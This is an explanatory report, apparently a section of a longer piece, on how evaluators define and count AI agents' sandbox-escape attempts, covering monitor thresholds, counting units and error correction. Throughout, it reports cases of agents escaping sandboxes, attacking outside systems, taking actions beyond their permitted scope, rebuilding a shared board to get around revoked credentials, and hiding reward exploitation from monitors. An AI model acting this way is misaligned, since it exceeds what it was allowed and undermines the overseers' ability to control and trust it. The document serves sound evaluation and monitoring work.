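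The high threshold gives nearly the right rate, partly by luck, because its 50 false flags roughly cancel its 40 misses. It also makes the rate less sensitive to error when the evaluator corrects the count with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the evaluator overestimates the false-positive rate by a tenth, the corrected rate is 0.09% with the high threshold and negative with the low one. But the high threshold would be a poor safeguard in a live alarm, because it would let 40 of 100 attempts continue.

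Long runs make automatic stopping even harder. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely contains more than 2,000 actions. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean action in 1,000 and ended the run at the first flag would stop about 87% of clean runs of that length. It would need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 20,000 per action to stop no more than a tenth of them. Denying one action and letting the agent continue, as auto mode does, makes each error less disruptive, which allows a lower threshold for flagging.

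The two uses also differ in how much evidence the detector can use. A detector that blocks an action has to classify it before its result exists, whereas one that only counts attempts can use the whole transcript, the network log and the agent's later explanation. Stopping a run also prevents anyone from observing whether the attempt would have succeeded, so an evaluator who wants to measure successful escapes may prefer to let the run continue inside a second sandbox, as SandboxEscapeBench and Siren do.

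In training, acting on a flag can make the detector less accurate in future. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, which would lower the flag rate. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. Anthropic likewise modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

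OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags during training to spot new behaviour and setbacks, which helps the company decide whether to continue or change a run. A detector with a steady error rate can be useful for this even if it is too inaccurate to stop anything automatically. A rise in flagged samples from 1% to 2% is informative as long as the detector, its threshold and the mix of tasks have stayed the same.

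## How thresholds and counting rules define an escape attempt

Two evaluators can agree on everything the agents did in the same transcripts and still publish different rates. After Anthropic disclosed its three incidents in July 2026, Good Morning America reported that the company's models "had escaped", and attributed this to the company. But according to Anthropic's own account, Claude never deliberately attempted to escape its test environment. The incidents would count as three escapes under the first description and as no escape attempts under the second.

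### One set of cases, four definitions

An evaluator might require that the agent crossed a boundary, that it exploited a flaw in the sandbox, that it intended to leave, or that it broke an instruction. The answers differ from case to case:

| Case | Crossed a boundary? | Exploited a flaw in the sandbox? | Intended to leave? | Broke an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes, a previously unknown one | Probably, since they had to defeat controls | Yes, if a technical barrier counts as an instruction |
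| Anthropic's runs disclosed in July | Only the boundary that the evaluators had meant to set | No, the path was open | Anthropic denied it | No, the prompts set no limits on where to look |
| AISI's agents in July | Not the sandbox's, but they exceeded the scope of the test | No | They had no need to, as AISI had given them internet access | They went beyond the permitted scope |
| Claude Mythos Preview in an internal test | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a simulated user told it to | Not by escaping |
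| AISI's OpenClaw agent identifying its operator | Not in the first round | No, it read what the set-up exposed | Nothing shows it | No, its task was to find out what it could |
| A Siren agent reading a host file, with no rules stated | Yes | Yes, a planted one | Probably | No |
| The same Siren agent, told not to read host files | Yes | Yes, a planted one | Probably | Yes |

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people had lumped incidents like these together although they involved different failures. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports his objection and describes another case, in which a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. The Meta case doesn't count under a definition based on flaws in the sandbox, because the flaw was in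 the other company's system.

In the Mythos Preview case, the confusion is over whether the model had permission. Futurism reports that a simulated user instructed it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) also mentions the instruction, yet describes the model as reaching the internet "without authorisation". Both descriptions could be right, because an instruction to break out may not cover everything the agent does once it is out. But the run would count as an escape, though not as a disobedient one.

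The last column also depends on how the evaluator words the prompt. If Anthropic's prompts in July had told Claude not to use the internet, instead of wrongly telling it that there was none, the same actions would have broken an instruction. An evaluator who adopts the wording that Anthropic now recommends could record a higher rate of broken instructions even if agents behave as before, although the clearer wording will probably stop some agents from taking those actions.

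### Why intent is hard to count

A definition that requires intent excludes accidents, but applying it takes evidence of what the agent believed. The experiments that led Anthropic to back away from its stronger claims about Claude's beliefs had different results for each model.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make the network look more clearly real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise. The internal research model tested its surroundings at length and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica of the internet.

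If "intended" means knowingly attacking a real system, Opus 4.7's four runs count, Mythos 5's run is disputed, and the internal model's run probably doesn't count, because the model stopped once it realised the target was real. If "intended" means knowingly doing something forbidden, Opus 4.7's runs don't count either. An evaluator could therefore classify between zero and five of the six runs as intentional without disputing any event in the transcripts.

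Siren's label for misaligned use avoids part of this problem because it depends on what a reasonable reading of the scenario allows, not what the agent believed. Evaluators can apply this standard to an agent whose reasoning they can't see, which makes agents from different developers easier to compare. They still have to agree on which readings are reasonable, but they can settle that by studying the prompt.

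### An alarm and a count at the same company

In August, Anthropic used two definitions. Its live classifier responds when a model tries to "aggressively probe or escape" its test environment, or when it gains internet access "unexpectedly". Its search of stored transcripts counted a case as an escape only if the model exploited a flaw in the sandbox and reached a system that should have been closed to it.

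The classifier's definition covers failed attempts, probing by an agent that never tries to leave, and cases where an agent simply finds it has internet access. The adverbs "aggressively" and "unexpectedly" act as thresholds without numbers. A judge has to decide how much probing is aggressive, and whether internet access is unexpected depends on what the evaluators had planned. The clause on internet access would not have applied to AISI's agents, since AISI had connected them on purpose.

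Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the agent only probes aggressively in 40, tries an exploit that fails in eight, reaches the internet through a misconfiguration in five, and exploits a flaw and gets out in one. Even with no labelling errors, the rate is 5.4% under the classifier's definition, which includes all 54 of these runs, and 0.1% under the definition used in the search, which includes only the last.

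Anthropic's search treated misconfigurations as a separate category. In SandboxEscapeBench, the successful routes out of the containers included well-known misconfigurations as well as published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026). An agent's exit through a careless setting would therefore count as an escape in the benchmark but might appear only under misconfigurations in Anthropic's search. Anthropic's finding of no escapes also covers only evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, which excludes the outside environments where the July incidents happened.

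### How Siren's escape rate shrank in the press

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found in Siren that recent Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but used the bait in a misaligned way in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Several news reports wrongly gave 0.6% to 1.6% as the rate at which the models reached outside.

Punto Informatico wrote that the 5.5 models leave the sandbox 0.6% to 1.6% of the time, and concluded that the misalignment problem had practically disappeared. The Russian report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* gave the same range, but as the share of cases in which the models *tried* to get out. The correct figure for reaching outside the sandbox is at least 13 times higher.

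Other reports were vaguer. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), wrote that the recent models "fell for the honeypot" and that the older ones "went rogue". Both phrases describe misaligned use, but a reader could easily take them for different behaviours. ETV Bharat's article gives both the "went rogue" figures and the 21% to 32% from Anthropic's announcement, without explaining how they relate. In China, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, avoided this confusion by telling readers that the lower range is not the rate of attempts to cross the boundary.

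The choice of measure also changes how much the models seem to have improved. Misaligned use was 16 to 43 times as common in Mythos 5 as in the recent models. The press does not seem to have reported how often Mythos 5 reached outside the sandbox before the rules were stated, but Clubic's figures allow a rough estimate. Stating the rules made models reach outside 68% to 96% less often, and Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter of scenarios. Even the smallest reduction implies an original rate of roughly three-quarters. On this broader measure, Mythos 5's rate was only about two to five times that of the recent models.

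### Actions, runs, tasks and incidents

The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. In AISI's statement on its July incident, as quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the agents worked on one challenge 122 times and took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The reviewers had more than 212,000 messages to search, so the same events give three very different rates:

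| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Message | 19 actions in over 212,000 messages | About 0.009% |
| Run | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Task | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Someone who has to review flagged messages needs the first rate, and someone deciding whether to start another run of this challenge needs the second. The third is nearly meaningless with only one task, but with hundreds of tasks it would show how widespread the behaviour is.

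Counting incidents instead of the runs or agents involved can reverse a comparison between companies. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, involving seven runs in total. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, but about 700 agents took part in it.

It isn't always obvious where one incident ends. Scientific American describes agents that shared exploits and credentials on an improvised message board. After the company deleted the board and revoked the credentials, the agents built another board by a different method. An evaluator could count this as one incident because the agents resumed the same collaboration, or as two because they got around two sets of controls.

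When agents attempt each task several times, evaluators can count escapes per run or per task. If an agent has a 40% chance of escaping in every run, it will escape at least once in five runs on about 92% of tasks. If it instead always escapes on 40% of tasks and never on the others, the share of tasks with an escape is 40%. The rate per run is 40% in both cases, so readers who see only that rate can't tell whether the agent can escape on most tasks or on a minority.

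### From a flagged command to a flagged run

If a single flagged command makes a whole run positive, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000, with independent errors, will flag about 5% of clean 50-command runs and about 26% of clean 300-command runs. An agent that works in many small steps can therefore appear far more likely to attempt escape than one that does the same work in a few long scripts, even if neither ever tries.

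Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may retry a harmless command ten times, and a detector that wrongly flags the first try will probably flag the rest. If all false flags came in groups of ten, only about 3% of the 300-command runs would contain any, although the average number of false flags per run would be the same. Evaluators should therefore measure the false-positive rate on whole runs instead of calculating it from the rate per command.

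Another option is to require at least two flags before counting a run as positive. If errors are independent, this reduces the share of clean 300-command runs counted as positive from 26% to about 4%. It also excludes any real attempt that triggers only one flag, such as a single successful command. The rule would be reasonable for detecting persistent probing, but it could miss the most skilful escapes.

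### When one run has several histories

A single run can contain more than one version of events. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants. They built their tests on Petri, a tool in which an evaluator language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The evaluator model can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach, which leaves a run with several branches.

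Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch only, for any branch, and as an average over all branches. Suppose an agent tries to escape in the first of three branches, the evaluator model rolls the conversation back twice, and the agent behaves well in the other two. If every run in a batch went this way, the published rate of escape attempts would be 0% by the last branch, 100% by any branch, and 33% by the average.

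Rollbacks often happen after the tested model refuses or says that it might be in a test. A cautious agent that keeps refusing may therefore get more branches, and so more chances to do something wrong. If each branch has an independent 5% chance of containing an attempt, the chance of a positive label under the any-branch rule is 5% for an agent with one branch and 19% for an agent with four.

Using only the last branch makes the result depend partly on what the evaluator model was looking for when it rolled back. Souly and colleagues use this rule in one comparison to measure how well their set-up can find a branch in which the target model doesn't mention being tested. Averaging across branches makes the result less sensitive to the number of branches, but it no longer gives the share of runs that contain an attempt.

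The any-branch rule also gives a judge more opportunities for error. Souly and colleagues used it when a language model graded their transcripts for sabotage. The judge flagged some runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and found that every flag they checked was false. The researchers therefore relied on human review and reported no confirmed sabotage, whereas the judge's labels alone would have given a low but positive rate.

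### Correcting a rate for known errors

Even with a clear definition and unit, false flags and misses distort the rate. Evaluators often write the Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors with specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{apparent rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 runs with 100 real attempts, the correction recovered the true rate of 0.1%. Suppose the detector's real false-positive rate on these runs is 0.9%, but the evaluator still assumes 1%. The detector flags 90 real attempts and about 899 clean runs, so the apparent rate is 0.989%. The corrected rate is then −0.012%, which is equivalent to −12 attempts instead of the actual 100.

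Publishing the negative number is better than replacing it with zero and reporting that no attempts occurred. A negative result suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit these runs or that sampling error is larger than the effect, and a zero would hide both possibilities.

In this example, a one-percentage-point error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in the sensitivity shifts it by only about 0.001 points. When attempts are rare, evaluators who rely on the correction should therefore put most of their labelling effort into clean runs.

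Reading the flagged runs removes the false-positive rate from the calculation altogether. If reviewers confirm 90 of the 1,089 flags, the evaluator can divide by the sensitivity to estimate the number of real attempts:

$$\frac{90}{0.9} = 100.$$

If the evaluator wrongly put the sensitivity at 80%, the estimate would be about 113, still close. Reviewers have to read 1,089 transcripts, far fewer than the roughly 38,000 labelled clean runs needed to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The method works only if the reviewers judge the flags correctly and the detector catches enough attempts for the division to give a meaningful estimate.

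Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the individual rates if the detector makes the same errors on both. Suppose a second agent attempts escape in 200 of 100,000 runs, and the evaluator again assumes a false-positive rate of 1% when the true rate is 0.9%. The corrected rates are −0.012% and 0.088%. Both are too low, but the difference of 0.1 percentage points between them is correct. However, the 95% margin of error on that difference is also about 0.1 points, so even 200,000 runs are barely enough to distinguish an agent from one that attempts escape twice as often.

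Evaluators measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity against labels that people have assigned. The corrected rate therefore estimates how often runs meet the labellers' definition of an escape attempt, even if the judge's prompt defines it differently. If the judge flags any probing but the labellers count only exploited flaws, probing that exploits no flaw is a false positive, and the correction subtracts it. This can be a sensible way to combine a wide detector with a narrow count, but readers need to know which definition the labellers used.

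### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

Broad definitions give earlier warning because lesser behaviour is more common than serious incidents. In 1,700 Siren scenarios, a 21% rate of reaching outside is about 357 cases, while a 0.6% rate of misaligned use is about ten. If a change in training raised both rates by half, cases of reaching outside would rise to about 535 and cases of misaligned use to about 15. A developer would notice the first increase at once but could easily mistake the second for chance.

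A broad count can also reveal a weak sandbox before anything escapes it. Anthropic's August search found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling, so counting only escapes would have given the company little reason to change anything. The search also found misconfigurations that models had used, and Anthropic is now fixing them.

Broad counts include behaviour that nobody objects to. According to Infobae, giving Siren's agents a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox lowered their rate of escape attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points. But an agent has to notice a flaw, and perhaps check it, before reporting it. A label that includes looking outside the sandbox could therefore group an agent that reports a flaw, as the developer wants, with one that steals a password.

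Narrow definitions of an escape attempt produce fewer false accusations. They are also easier to verify, since evaluators can often confirm from system calls or a network log that an agent exploited a flaw and reached a closed system. Two evaluators with the same logs should usually agree on that, whereas they might argue at length about whether a scan was aggressive.

Narrow rates, which count only successful escapes, depend on the sandbox as well as the agent, so they are less comparable than they seem. A company that repairs its sandbox can reduce its escape rate to zero while its agents try as often as ever. An agent that tries an exploit and fails has shown much the same willingness to escape as one that succeeds. The attempt therefore matters more when judging the agent, although the outcome matters more when judging the danger to outsiders.

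The number of opportunities matters too. BTW Media rightly argues that the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review describe the scope of the review and should not serve as the denominator of a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity. For example, the four Opus 4.7 runs all came from one evaluation. If Anthropic had run that evaluation ten times, its rate would be 40%, and adding 100,000 runs of unrelated tasks to the denominator would not make the model safer there. The overall rate is still useful for estimating how often reviewers will find such a case in a similar archive.

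Evaluators can use more than one definition of an escape attempt. For each run, they can record separately whether the agent looked for a way out, tried one, got out, and used what it found, and whether its instructions prohibited this. They can then publish every count so readers can pick the one that fits their question. Siren's three measures are a step in this direction, but the press coverage shows that each number needs its full label beside it, because readers will otherwise mislabel it.

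### What to state beside a rate

For anyone else to interpret a rate of escape attempts, the evaluator has to state:

- the definition given to the detector and to the human labellers, including how it treats looking, failed attempts, misconfigurations and escapes that the prompt requested;
- what the agent's instructions said about the sandbox, the permitted targets and the network;
- the unit of counting, and how flags on actions, segments or branches combine into one label;
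- the number of runs, tasks and different sandboxes, and how many of the runs offered a way out;
- what happened to runs that crashed, that the judge refused to label or that nobody searched;
- the judge's model version and prompt, the records it could read, and the threshold for a positive label;
- the sensitivity and false-positive rate with their margins of error, and the kind of runs used to measure them;
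- the raw count, the number of flags that people confirmed and any corrected rate;
- the conditions of the test, such as the token budget, which safeguards were switched off and whether the agents could influence one another.

AISI's statement, as Schneier quotes it, meets several of these requirements. It gives the number of challenges, runs, affected runs and actions, and how many of the actions came from each model. A reader can calculate a rate per run and see that one challenge produced every case. But whether an action is "unsanctioned" depends on what the prompt permitted, and the counts don't show how many such actions the reviewers might have missed.
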